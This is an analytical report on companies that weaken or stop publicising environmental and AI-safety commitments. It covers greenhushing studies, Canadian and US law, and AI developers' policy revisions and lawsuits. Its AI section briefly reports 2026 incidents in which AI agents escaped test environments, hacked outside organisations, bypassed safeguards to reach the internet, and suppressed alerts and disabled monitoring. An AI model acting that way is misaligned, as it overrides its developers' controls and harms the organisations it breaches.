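Some companies have probably gone quiet for fear of being called hypocrites. The best evidence comes from Carlos and Lewis, who found that firms with strong environmental reputations became less likely to advertise a green credential when critics attacked their environmental record. The biggest recent cases, among Canadian oil producers and American listed companies, have more to do with new laws and politics.

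### A credential that companies stopped advertising

The Dow Jones Sustainability Index lists companies that outside assessors rate among the most sustainable in their industries. Membership is public and reflects well on a company, so researchers can tell a company that is keeping quiet from one that has nothing to report, as they could with the audits in the Peak District. Carlos and Lewis followed members over several years and recorded whether each one publicised its membership.

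They then looked at how companies responded to two kinds of threat. The first was an environmental shareholder resolution, in which some investors ask the rest to vote on a demand about the company's environmental conduct. The second was press coverage of protests, boycotts and lawsuits, measured by the number of articles. After a resolution, the chance that a company with a strong environmental reputation would publicise its membership fell by 12.5 percentage points relative to one with a weak reputation. Each article lowered it by 3.6 points on the same comparison, so three or four articles had about as much effect as one resolution, if the effects add up.

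Both figures are differences between two groups, so neither shows how much one group changed. Suppose half the companies in each group publicise their membership in a year without a resolution. After a resolution, the share might rise to 55% among weakly reputed companies and fall to 42.5% among strongly reputed ones. The gap would be 12.5 points, although the strongly reputed companies' share fell by only 7.5. These shares are invented, but Carlos and Lewis did find that weakly reputed firms publicised their membership more when they were under threat, so part of the gap comes from that increase.

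The two reactions are consistent. A company without a green reputation can use its membership as a defence, and it has little reputation to lose if the defence fails. A company with a green reputation that advertises its membership during a protest reminds people of the standard it is accused of missing. If its managers had expected their good reputation to protect the company, they would have had good reason to mention its record then.

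Carlos and Lewis also found a stronger effect when the threat was in the same area as the credential. This is the best reason to think that the companies feared looking hypocritical. A protest about pollution contradicts a claim to be green, but a wage dispute is just bad publicity. Managers who only wanted to stay out of the news would have gone quiet after either.

Legal caution could also produce much the same pattern. One of the threats was a lawsuit, and a company's environmental claims are most useful to a plaintiff in an environmental case, so lawyers would advise the most caution when the threat and the credential were in the same area. But they would presumably have given companies with weak reputations the same advice, and those companies spoke up more. The legal explanation works only if companies with strong reputations had more to lose in court, perhaps because they had made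 more claims that a plaintiff could quote.

Activists also choose their targets. They might pick a company because it has been boasting, as the campaigners against Safeway did, and its publicity might have died down anyway. Or they might pick a company whose conduct has recently got worse. Its managers would know that the assessors' rating was out of date, so staying quiet about it would be closer to honesty than to hiding a true claim. Carlos and Lewis inferred the motive from companies' behaviour. Statistical controls can adjust for measurable differences between companies, but not for what managers privately know about their factories.

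Even taken at face value, the result is only a tendency, since a gap of 12.5 points is about one company in eight. The companies also gave up very little by staying quiet, because they kept their place in the index. A company that deletes a promise, by contrast, frees itself from a commitment.

### What would protect the company?

The cases that follow involve several fears at once, which differ in what would keep the company safe. A company that fears a charge of hypocrisy is safe if its conduct matches its words. If it fears liability for claims it can't prove, it also needs evidence that would satisfy a regulator or a court. If it fears people who object to environmental work itself, good conduct makes things worse. In Carlos and Lewis's study, the critics wanted companies to do more for the environment, so political hostility to green policies probably doesn't explain their silence.

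### Surveys of companies that keep quiet

Much of the press coverage of greenhushing goes back to two surveys by South Pole, a climate consultancy that also develops carbon offsets. The first, reported by The Japan Times (2022), covered 1,200 large companies in 12 countries. All of them had net-zero targets, which are promises to cut greenhouse gas emissions and balance out whatever remains. Most had also set "science-based" targets, which match what climate scientists say is necessary, but 23% did not plan to publicise them.

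South Pole reported that the exact reasons firms had gone quiet "remain unclear", according to texfash's *Under Cover*. It suggested that companies might fear criticism, or that science-based targets might have become too common to be worth announcing, which would have nothing to do with hypocrisy.

The second survey covered more than 1,400 companies in 14 sectors. In its announcement, South Pole (2024) reported that most of the surveyed companies in nine sectors were deliberately communicating less about the climate. It also reported that 58% were doing so among companies that found it as hard as before, or harder, to communicate their climate work. NewClimate Institute, a German research group, puts the share at about a quarter of the companies. That contradicts the claim about nine sectors if the claim covers every company surveyed, because a majority in nine sectors would already be about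 a third of the total if the sectors were similar in size. The sector figures probably cover only the narrower group as well.

The companies mostly cited new regulations and a lack of guidance on good practice, but 57% of oil and gas companies and 51% of environmental services companies cited scrutiny by investors. That answer is hard to interpret, because an oil company might fear looking hypocritical if investors catch it missing its climate target, or it might fear being accused of spending their money on the climate. South Pole also found that 81% of all the companies thought communicating about net zero was good for their bottom line, so many of those going quiet probably expected their silence to hurt their profits.

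NewClimate Institute doubts that the trend exists. It points out that nobody independently checked what the companies told South Pole, and that its own reviews of more than 70 corporate climate strategies since 2022 found no sign of greenhushing. It did find companies withdrawing claims to be carbon neutral. Such claims usually rest on offsetting, in which a company pays for emission cuts elsewhere and subtracts them from its own total. Danone dropped its carbon-neutral claims for brands such as Evian and promised to cut methane emissions from fresh milk by 30% by 2030. Volvo Group dropped them for particular factories but gave more detail about emissions from its suppliers and vehicles. These changes look like corrections, since each company replaced a doubtful claim with one that outsiders can check.

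The institute also notes that French and Swedish companies, which admitted to greenhushing most often in South Pole's survey, cited a lack of data to support their claims as one reason. A company that drops a claim it can't support isn't hiding good work, or at least can't know that it is.

NewClimate Institute's researchers read what companies publish, so they would miss an achievement that a company never mentioned. The institute also defines greenhushing as backsliding from transparent, well-supported communication, which excludes companies that never communicated well. And it studies some of the largest companies in the world, which may find it harder to stay silent than a mid-sized manufacturer would. South Pole asked companies about their silence but didn't check the answers. Neither organization is neutral, since South Pole sells the offsets behind many of the withdrawn claims and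 NewClimate Institute campaigns for stricter rules on them.

So the surveys are decent evidence that many companies feel uneasy about making climate claims. They are poor evidence that those companies have done more than they admit, and even weaker evidence that companies stay quiet for fear of looking hypocritical.

### Canada's oil sands producers

The clearest case of sudden silence comes from Canada. The Pathways Alliance represented the country's six largest producers in the oil sands, deposits of heavy, sticky oil, mainly in Alberta, that take a lot of energy to extract. In its *Q and A* (2022), the group said its plan would cut emissions by 22 million tonnes a year by 2030 and reach net zero by 2050. The main project was a network to capture carbon dioxide at the producers' sites and store it underground. Another page, *Creating a clear path to net-zero emissions from operations*,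 described the plan as ambitious but achievable. The words "from operations" exclude emissions from burning the oil.

Pathways Alliance deleted everything on its website on 19 June 2024, according to DeSmog's *Canada Oil Companies Delete Carbon Capture Mentions on Websites Before New Regulations* (2024). That day, Canada's Senate passed Bill C-59, which amended the Competition Act, and the bill became law on 20 June (Canada Climate Law Initiative, 2024). In the notice that replaced the content, the group called the removal "a direct consequence of the new legislation" and said it still believed its environmental statements were true (Pathways Alliance, 2024).

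A company that believes its claims can still have reason to fear this law, because a true statement could break it if the company lacked the right kind of proof. The amendments prohibited claims about a business's environmental benefits without "adequate and proper substantiation in accordance with internationally recognized methodology". According to LawNow's *Greenwashing*, the penalty could be as much as $10 million, three times what the company gained from the deception, or 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. For a company with revenue of $40 billion, 3% would be $1.2 billion. From June 2025, private parties such as environmental groups could also take complaints to the Competition Tribunal, which previously only the government's Competition Bureau could do.

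Global News' *Oilsands group removes online content as anti-greenwashing rules poised to become law* reports that the chief executives of the six companies complained that the rule was so vague that it "opens the door for frivolous litigation". The timing also points to legal risk, which rose between 18 and 20 June while the threat of embarrassment stayed the same. Pathways removed everything, not only its forecasts, which suggests caution about a new law more than a judgement about each claim. Other groups reacted at the same time, including the Canadian Association of Petroleum Producers, which cut back the information on its website.

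Some of the deleted claims may not have been true, so the removal doesn't necessarily count as strategic silence, even if the law prompted it. The Narwhal, a Canadian environmental news site, pointed to a Super Bowl advertisement in which the group said its companies had "joined forces" on technology that would cut emissions by millions of tonnes a year. At the time of the deletion, the companies had not gone ahead with the project and were seeking billions in public subsidies for it. *Greenwashing, net-zero, and the oil sands in Canada*, a study of 183 of the group's public documents, found extensive signs of greenwashing. If the study is right, the deletion was part of what Parliament wanted the law to achieve.

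Many other Canadian companies seem to have had something to correct. In National Magazine's *From greenwashing to greenhushing*, Conor Chell, a lawyer at KPMG, said that the "vast majority" of companies had removed or significantly revised their disclosures. Castanet's *Greenwashing rules to be scaled back, but scope of change remains unclear* reports that KPMG found one or two potential misrepresentations on each page of the sustainability reports it assessed, and that almost a third of these involved overly broad language. KPMG sells advice on this subject, and the misrepresentations are only potential, but its findings are a reason to doubt that most of the removed statements were sound.

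### What came back

Some of Pathways' content returned in a more careful form. In Pathways Alliance's *Carbon capture and storage (CCS)*, the group's president says the technology has "the potential to improve emissions intensity". Emissions intensity is the amount of greenhouse gas released per barrel, and it can fall while total emissions rise. If a producer cut its emissions per barrel by 10% and increased its output by 20%, its total emissions would rise by 8%. The page also mentions Quest, a facility whose storage, unlike a goal for 2050, can be measured. Quest has stored more than 9 million tonnes of carbon dioxide since 2015.

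The net-zero promise was slower to return. Pathways Alliance wrote in *Canada's Competition Act amendments* (2025) that the law had "inhibited" its ability to discuss its efforts as it used to. By then the Competition Bureau had published guidelines on how it would apply the rules, but Pathways objected that the guidelines were not binding.

The government came round to part of this view. In its November 2025 budget, it said the rules were having "the opposite of the desired effect" and that some parties were slowing or reversing their environmental work. Bill C-15 then loosened the law on 26 March 2026. MLT Aikins' *Competition Bureau Provides Clarity On Compliance With The Competition Act’s “anti-greenwashing” Provisions* (2026) sets out the changes:

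| | Under the 2024 amendments | Since March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about a product's environmental benefits | Need adequate and proper testing | The same |
| Claims about a business or its activities | Need adequate and proper substantiation using an internationally recognized methodology | Need adequate and proper substantiation, with no set methodology |
| Private complaints to the Tribunal | Possible from June 2025 | No longer possible for environmental claims about a business or its activities |

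The law firm BD&P complained in *Budget 2025* that the government had described broader changes in the budget. The Competition Bureau updated its guidelines on 23 October 2026 and now accepts a company's own method of measuring its benefits. However, the Bureau gives no definitive test of when such a method is rigorous enough, according to Gowling WLG's *The Grass Is Greener… But Is The Guidance Clearer?* (2026).

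If legal risk was the main reason for the companies' silence, as they say, they should start making specific climate claims again now that the disputed methodology rule and most of the private complaints have gone. A company that stays silent for another two years will find it harder to blame the law, though it could still point to the requirement to substantiate its claims.

### A bank that blamed the same law

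The Royal Bank of Canada went further in April 2025, when it dropped a commitment to provide $500 billion in sustainable finance. It gave the same explanation, that the amendments had limited what it could share about its progress. LawNow accepts this explanation and lists the bank alongside the pension fund manager CPP Investments, which dropped a target of net zero by 2050. Jennifer Quaid, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told National Magazine that the bank's explanation was "a cover". She suspects that sustainable finance wasn't profitable enough, or that companies didn't want to irritate Donald Trump.

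Quaid has the better argument about the commitment itself. A rule about proof can explain why a bank stops publishing figures, but the bank could have kept the goal internally or found a way to substantiate it. Julien Beaulieu, a lawyer who researches corporate climate responsibility, suggests the bank may have kept pursuing the goal and only stopped marketing the work. That would be greenhushing, but nobody can confirm it without figures on the bank's lending, and the bank says the law restricts its reporting on several of its measures. The bank's statement is also consistent with legal caution, political caution or a change of plan. Fear of being called hypocritical is a less likely explanation, because a bank that was meeting its goal would have had little to be embarrassed about.

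Some lawyers who advise Canadian companies believe that climate and sustainability work has continued. Chell says many organisations have toned down their public statements but continue their sustainability projects, and Lisa DeMarco of the law firm Resilient sees no "huge change" in what companies are doing about climate risks. Both lawyers are well placed to know, although their clients may not be typical.

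### American companies and the ESG label

American companies have also had legal reasons to drop climate claims. Activists sued the meat producer Tyson Foods over its net-zero ambition and its "climate-smart" beef, and Tyson agreed in a settlement to stop making net-zero claims, according to the law firm Katten. New York's attorney general sued another meat producer, JBS, alleging that it had made no meaningful progress towards its net-zero goal. A court dismissed the case but let the state try again, and the two sides settled in October 2025. The state was in effect accusing JBS of hypocrisy, so a company watching the case could not easily separate the fear of being sued from the fear of being called a hypocrite. Tyson's settlement required it to stop making net-zero claims, so we can infer little about what the company would have chosen.

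American listed companies have also reported a different pressure, opposition to ESG (environmental, social and governance matters). Khrystyna Bochkay, an accounting professor at the University of Miami, summarised her work on this with Thorsten Sellhorn and Katharina Weiß in a post for ECGI, a corporate governance research network. Before 2024, companies almost never mentioned such opposition in their 10-Ks, the annual reports they file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. From 2024, they increasingly listed political opposition, anti-ESG laws and legal challenges among the risks to their business.

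In the same year they sharply reduced their use of terms such as "ESG", "net zero" and "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and wrote more about "human capital management", "energy transition" and "supply-chain resilience". Many companies seemed to be discussing similar subjects in less political language. Fewer formally adopted the reporting standards of the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB), although adoption continued to grow outside the United States.

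Bochkay calls one interpretation of this "ESG camouflage". The label has become a liability, but investors and lenders still want the information, so companies drop the label and keep at least some of the information. This tactic would do little for a company that fears being called a hypocrite. If it falsely says that it is cutting emissions, the contradiction is the same whether the heading reads "net zero" or "energy transition". Changing the heading helps only against people who object to the heading itself. The contrast with other countries also suggests that the motive is political, because journalists and activists in Europe are just as able to accuse a company of hypocrisy.

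This case also has better evidence of motive than Carlos and Lewis had, because the companies wrote down their concerns. The evidence is not conclusive, since they also listed reputational risks from their sustainability commitments, which could include the embarrassment of missing a target. Some of the legal risks they described also come from political opponents, who might sue a company for pursuing ESG goals at all. Proof that the company had met those goals would then be no defence.

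Companies that tell consumers and investors meaningfully different things can also create legal exposure with both, according to *Carbon Reduction Commitments and Greenwashing Liability* (2026). A company that promotes a climate target to investors but hides it from the public might avoid a political row and still end up in court.

### Did the information survive?

In 2024, American companies seemed to have changed only the vocabulary of their sustainability reports. By 2025, however, Bochkay and her co-authors also saw declines in how much companies disclosed about sustainability and in how much they wrote about taking action. She concludes that they can't yet tell whether companies are disguising their sustainability reporting or cutting back on it more broadly.

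Evidence on what companies do is more reassuring than evidence on what they disclose, but less precise. McCarthy Tétrault's *Climate Disclosure in Canada* (2026) cites a Harvard study of 75 leading international companies before and after the 2024 American election. Only 13% scaled back their sustainability efforts or their public messages about them, while 32% increased their efforts. The 13% combines companies that did less with companies that said less, so it doesn't show how common greenhushing was. McCarthy Tétrault also cites a report by the accounting firm PwC, in which 82% of companies had kept or accelerated their climate commitments. The other 18% had reduced their ambitions because of higher costs, scarcer capital and uncertain policy. Fear of looking hypocritical was not among the reasons, but few companies would admit to it.

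## Did fear of hypocrisy charges cause the changes at AI developers?

Fear of hypocrisy charges probably did not cause most of the changes. Competition, restructuring and politics explain particular edits better. When AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, both companies responded by talking about safety more, whereas a company afraid of looking hypocritical would be expected to say less. The fear may still have affected how developers worded their promises, but its effect on wording is hard to distinguish from that of a fear of lawsuits.

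### The best case for the hypocrisy explanation

The hypocrisy explanation is most plausible if it is limited to promises. Developers would still talk about safety but avoid statements that a future accident could contradict. OpenAI cut an aim from its 2024 tax form but added descriptions of work it had already done. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause and now publishes reports on the risks of its models. An accident might show that Anthropic should have paused, but it wouldn't make an honest report of earlier tests dishonest.

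The explanation also fits which developers weakened their policies most. Carlos and Lewis found that the companies that went quiet when attacked were those with strong environmental reputations. In Zhu's data, OpenAI weakened 94% of the existing commitments it materially changed and Anthropic weakened 88% across two revisions, compared with 65% at xAI and 46% at Meta. Anthropic has relied more on a reputation for safety than xAI or Meta has. But developers that began with demanding promises also had more to weaken, and Meta's figure is based on only 24 changes.

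A developer can be sued over its old promises. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, calling its promises about safety and security deceptive, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored warning signs despite assuring the public that it tested under strict controls and constant oversight, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. A company that had promised nothing would not face that part of the case. But OpenAI made its best-known edits to its safety language before the attack, so the lawsuit can't have caused them.

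Anthropic also disclosed some of its fears in its prospectus, the document it had to publish before selling shares to the public, which describes the business and its risks for investors. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports a warning that failing to manage safety risks could damage the company's brand. That is a fear of losing reputation, but not clearly of being penalized for hypocrisy. Anthropic also warns that an incident at any frontier developer could cause "broad reputational damage to the AI industry", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Such damage would affect even companies that had never mentioned safety.

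NDTV Profit reports another warning in Anthropic's prospectus, that the company could face a backlash for taking a position on sensitive issues or for failing to take one. Anthropic's lawyers evidently didn't think silence was safe. But lawyers list almost every conceivable danger in a prospectus, so a warning there is poor evidence that executives worry about it.

### The rival explanations

A developer might drop a costly promise because its rivals have made none. It might rewrite its documents to attract investors or during a restructuring. It might avoid words that annoy a US government hostile to AI regulation. Its lawyers might cut sentences that a plaintiff could quote, or someone might notice that a promise was badly drafted and can't be kept. If each of these pressures acted alone, the edits would follow different patterns:

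| Explanation | When wording changes | Who moves first | Which wording goes | Does practice change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of hypocrisy charges | After an incident or accusation | Developers best known for safety | Prominent safety claims, wherever they appear | No |
| Competition | When rivals catch up or loosen their rules | Developers whose promises cost the most time | Rules on pausing, testing and release | Yes, once a rule would slow the company down |
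| Investors and restructuring | Around funding rounds, restructurings and share sales | Developers raising money | Mission statements, charters and filings | Not necessarily |
| US political hostility | After the change of government in January 2025 | Developers that want federal contracts or favour | Phrases linked to the previous government or to regulation | Not necessarily |
| Legal liability | After new laws or lawsuits | Developers most exposed to lawsuits | Specific promises, which give way to hedged ones | Not necessarily |
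| Correction | After someone finds that a promise is false or impossible | Developers that wrote detailed promises early | Only the faulty sentences | No, because it never matched |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. The last column is the most useful for testing the hypocrisy explanation, which requires safety work to continue after developers drop the safety language. That column also has the least public evidence.

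### How well do they fit the record?

Competition is the explanation best supported by the developers' own documents. In version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors" makes the company's duty to delay depend on what its rivals have done. OpenAI can likewise adjust its safeguards in response to a rival's release. Both companies wrote these conditions into their policies and announced them. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve AI. A company in that position has a reason not to promise a pause.

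Competition is also a more respectable reason than embarrassment, so developers might cite it even if it weren't the real one. And competition doesn't explain the edits to short public texts, since dropping "safely" from a tax form would not have helped OpenAI build models faster.

The restructuring explains that edit much better, since OpenAI settled its new corporate form weeks before it filed the new mission statement. Pressure from investors is harder to test, and doesn't help much to explain why a particular phrase disappeared, because it could lead a developer to talk either more or less about safety. Associated Press reporter Garance Burke writes in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) that the labs were presenting themselves as cautious market leaders just when they needed capital. Thezvi, however, found that Anthropic's prospectus played down the danger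 and made the company sound as normal as possible.

Anthropic's prospectus is a better test of legal caution, because misleading investors can lead to lawsuits. It mentions the "Company Purpose", developing advanced AI for the benefit of humanity, 42 times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Anthropic also writes that "we cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose". So when its lawyers were most worried about a claim, they kept it and added a disclaimer. That is standard practice in a prospectus, but it shows that a company can limit its liability without deleting the claim.

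In January 2026, California began to require large developers to publish their frameworks and justify material changes. If legal caution were leading developers to weaken their commitments, the law should have increased the share of changes that did so. Zhu found that this share was 78% before the law took effect and 72% afterwards. This is weak evidence against the legal explanation, because there were only twelve revisions in all and developers could have prepared for the law early.

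The timing of the early 2025 edits fits a political explanation. Google dropped its weapons pledge and Anthropic took down its list of White House commitments within weeks of Donald Trump's inauguration. By July 2026, however, Anthropic's Transparency Hub had a page on how the company was meeting its voluntary commitments. If Anthropic had deleted the list for fear of being held to it, it would have been better off not publishing this page, unless it thought the bad publicity from the deletion was worse.

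Politics is a poor explanation for Anthropic's largest revision. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, in the month version 3.0 took effect, Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology because the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A company softening its safety policy to please the president would hardly have refused those uses. Anthropic did cite the political climate, but as a reason not to expect regulation.

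The need to correct mistakes explains part of version 3.0, because Anthropic could not have met the security standard that its old policy seemed to require. But a correction should change only the faulty sentences, and Anthropic weakened 56 of the 60 existing commitments it changed. This explanation also overlaps most with fear of hypocrisy charges, because executives who know they can't keep a promise have good reason to expect to be called hypocrites.

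### Why quiet weakening doesn't look like greenhushing

A developer engaged in greenhushing would tighten its testing rules, for example, and leave the improvement out of its changelog. On the strict reading, Zhu found the opposite tendency, with developers failing to identify a larger share of weakenings than of strengthenings. Of the 31 commitments that disappeared altogether, 23 (74%) were missing from the developer's account or only vaguely mentioned, the highest share among the common outcomes.

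This doesn't rule out fear as a cause. A developer might loosen a rule quietly because it fears headlines about a broken promise. Those headlines would be fair, though, and the developer would be hiding a weakened rule, which isn't strategic silence.

Quietly deleting a promise also does little to reduce a hypocrisy penalty, because the penalty depends on what people believe the company promised. Customers who never learn that a promise is gone will be just as angry after an accident. A developer that wanted to lower their expectations would announce the change, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. A quiet edit is more useful later, when a journalist accuses the company of breaking its policy and a press officer can reply that the current version contains no such rule.

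Zhu considers two theories that might explain the pattern. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used "structural secrecy" to explain the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. In a large organisation people specialise, so nobody sees all the ways it has drifted from its own rules. At an AI developer, the people who write the changelog would list the changes they had worked on and miss the others. They would miss changes that strengthened safety language as often as changes that weakened it, because they would have no reason to overlook one kind more.

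The other theory is decoupling, in which an organisation shows outsiders formal commitments while doing something else. Such an organisation would advertise the rules it adds and say less about the ones it loosens. Zhu concludes that the pattern of developers' silence fits decoupling and not structural secrecy, but infers nothing about their intent.

The evidence is less one-sided than that conclusion suggests. For about a third of the changes, the developer's account mentioned the general subject but not what had happened to the commitment, as might happen if the changelog's writer remembered the themes of a revision but forgot the clauses. If one counts only the changes that developers left out completely, weakenings and strengthenings are almost equal, as structural secrecy predicts. Changelog writers may have been more interested in what was new, as Zhu suggests, but they also failed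 to identify 62% of the added commitments.

Decoupling in the full sense is a gap between what a developer's documents say and what it does, so comparing a policy with its changelog can't reveal it. The clearest evidence on conduct is that xAI removed its capability thresholds after its own model had exceeded them, which looks like a retreat. Evidence of strategic silence would have to show a developer continuing a practice it had stopped promising. The only example so far is Anthropic's assurance that it still honoured its White House commitments.

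### What developers said after the 2026 incidents

If fear of looking hypocritical makes developers say less about safety, they should have said less in the second half of 2026. The incidents in that period called their safety work into question, and Carlos and Lewis found that companies were most likely to stop advertising a credential when critics attacked them in the area it covered.

OpenAI announced an "unprecedented cyber incident" on 21 July and later published technical and independent reports on the Hugging Face attack, according to the Associated Press. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted outside cyber tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

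In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that neither it nor his former employer, OpenAI, was "acting responsibly". Anthropic replied by citing its tests for dangerous capabilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. It had loosened that policy in February. In Carlos and Lewis's study, the companies that advertised their green credentials when attacked had weak green reputations. Anthropic has a strong reputation for safety but still advertised its credentials, which suggests that it expected the policy to protect it.

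On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 3,800-word essay arguing that AI companies must slow down. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, endorsed it within nine hours. Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Three days later, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that the three companies were working together on safety.

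OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models later that month, after one of them bypassed its safeguards and reached the internet. At the end of September, both companies and four others signed voluntary commitments at the White House on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

California's lawsuit didn't stop OpenAI from speaking publicly about safety either. In the same week, OpenAI named four outside groups that would get access to its unreleased models, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president,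 Greg Brockman, published an essay proposing limits on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence, as Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports. Both companies' leaders pointed to their own recent pauses, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026).

If Amodei's account is accurate, Anthropic acted on some of this. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety, security and compliance, and was moving more than 100 others. But smaller research projects continued, so the delay would set Anthropic's progress back by less than six weeks.

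### Could the fear still be there?

Hugging Face knew that someone had attacked it, so silence from OpenAI would have looked like a cover-up. A defender of the hypocrisy explanation could therefore reply that OpenAI had no choice but to make its July announcement. That doesn't explain why OpenAI also reported in early October that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, which outsiders would have struggled to find out. Bonta cited this in his lawsuit six weeks later. Amodei also said that no security incident had prompted the delay in November.

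Another reply is that speaking up became more valuable. Berkowitz suggests that, with US elections seven weeks away, publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it didn't choose. David Sacks, a former Trump official who opposes a slowdown, dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their talk was "just another bid for regulatory capture". He meant that they wanted rules that would suit them and burden their competitors.

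Anthropic partly met Sacks's test by delaying its next model without a law, though only by six weeks, and thezvi had read its October prospectus as ruling out further slowing unless the whole industry joined in. It announced the delay eleven days after raising $81.3 billion on the stock market, when it no longer had to worry about discouraging buyers before the sale. OpenAI said that its September pause had hurt it competitively, and it wants common standards so that careful companies don't lose out. If the safety talk was meant to shape regulation, developers may still have feared being called hypocrites, but that fear was too weak to keep them quiet.

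The most convincing reply is that warning about danger isn't the same as promising safety. If Amodei warns that AI could do terrible harm and it does, he looks prescient. A company afraid of hypocrisy charges might therefore warn more and promise less. Anthropic did much the same in 2026 when it dropped its pause commitment and then called for a slower pace. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk also draws attention away from current dangers, such as military uses of AI.

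But the developers also made new promises. Outsiders could check whether the four groups got access to OpenAI's source code. Anthropic's 14-day wait is as specific as anything in its old policy, although only its staff could easily tell if the company broke it. These promises are smaller than the ones the companies withdrew, and Anthropic can extend or end the wait as it sees fit, but they are still easier to break than a warning.

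A company's warnings can also be used against it in court. In his lawsuit, Bonta points out that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. His office calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). If lawyers had controlled what OpenAI said, they would have had as much reason to cut its warnings as its promises. OpenAI's leaders published another warning two weeks after the lawsuit, but that is too soon to know how the case will affect the company's policies, which it may revise much later.

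### Direct evidence of motive

There appears to be no public interview, court exhibit or leaked message in which anyone at an AI developer says the company cut safety wording because it feared being called a hypocrite. No lawyer appears to have published advice to cut wording for that reason either. The available evidence is about other motives, and much of it comes from the companies themselves.

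The best evidence is Anthropic's explanation of version 3.0 of its policy, which deserves a moderate grade. Anthropic chose which reasons to give, but the policy matches them, because its conditions for delaying depend on competitors. Google's appeal to global competition and national security is weaker evidence because Google never connected it to the specific pledges it removed.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a first-person post about the aims behind such policies, offers a different kind of evidence. It describes a hope that companies' voluntary policies would become a floor for regulation if there was strong political will to reduce AI risk, and says they might be the best option available if the will was weak. The post adds that one of these benefits "doesn't rely on commitments being ironclad". Someone who thinks of the policies this way might not regard revising them as hypocrisy,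 even if readers had taken them as firm promises. This is one person's view, so it gets a low to moderate grade.

Former employees didn't discuss the edits, so their accounts are weak evidence here. Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", which supports competition as a general motive. Shoker criticized what the companies talk about but didn't say why they deleted anything.

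Bonta alleges that the Hugging Face attack resulted from a company culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety, according to CBS News. OpenAI replies that it takes the problem seriously and that the state has singled it out over a challenge every major lab has identified. If the case goes ahead, the state could demand internal messages about OpenAI's safety claims. Those messages may be the likeliest source of direct evidence about why OpenAI removed safety language, but they might not mention the removal, because the lawsuit is about what OpenAI promised.

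## What do outsiders lose when the words go?

California's lawsuit relies on promises that OpenAI made in public. Investors, injured users, employees and journalists can also use a developer's safety statements against it. When a developer deletes a specific promise, these people lose a standard to hold it to. They lose much less when it deletes a vague one, because they could do little with it. People can still sue over what a company said before the deletion.

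### Using a safety statement in court

American law offers five main routes:

| Route | Who can use it | What they have to show | Is vague wording enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity law and OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California | The state's attorney general | OpenAI broke the agreement or departed from its charitable purpose | Sometimes, because several duties don't depend on how the mission is worded |
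| Consumer protection | State attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission and, in many states, customers | A claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them | Usually not |
| Securities law | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission | A statement was materially false or misleading and, for fraud, the company knew or was reckless | Usually not |
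| Injury lawsuits | Injured people and their families | The company was careless or its product defective, and this caused the harm | Sometimes, as evidence of what the company knew |
| California's AI safety law, SB 53 | California's attorney general | The developer broke its own framework or misled people about catastrophic risk | Rarely |

Removing "safely" from OpenAI's tax form probably did little to weaken the attorney general's oversight. He supervises charities by holding them to their founding documents, and OpenAI's founding documents already stated the mission without that word. He can also rely on the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed that October so its restructuring could go ahead. It requires directors to consider only the mission on safety questions. To enforce that rule, he would need to prove that directors had considered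 profits, but not that a model was unsafe. The safety committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

The memorandum also requires the company to publish the OpenAI Charter, which contains the pledge to stop competing with a safer rival. OpenAI omitted that pledge from its 2026 principles. Taking the Charter down would break the agreement, but rewriting it might not. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before the nonprofit lets the company change its mission, but this requirement doesn't cover changes to the Charter. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. Members of the public can't enforce it, because its terms apply only to OpenAI and the attorney general.

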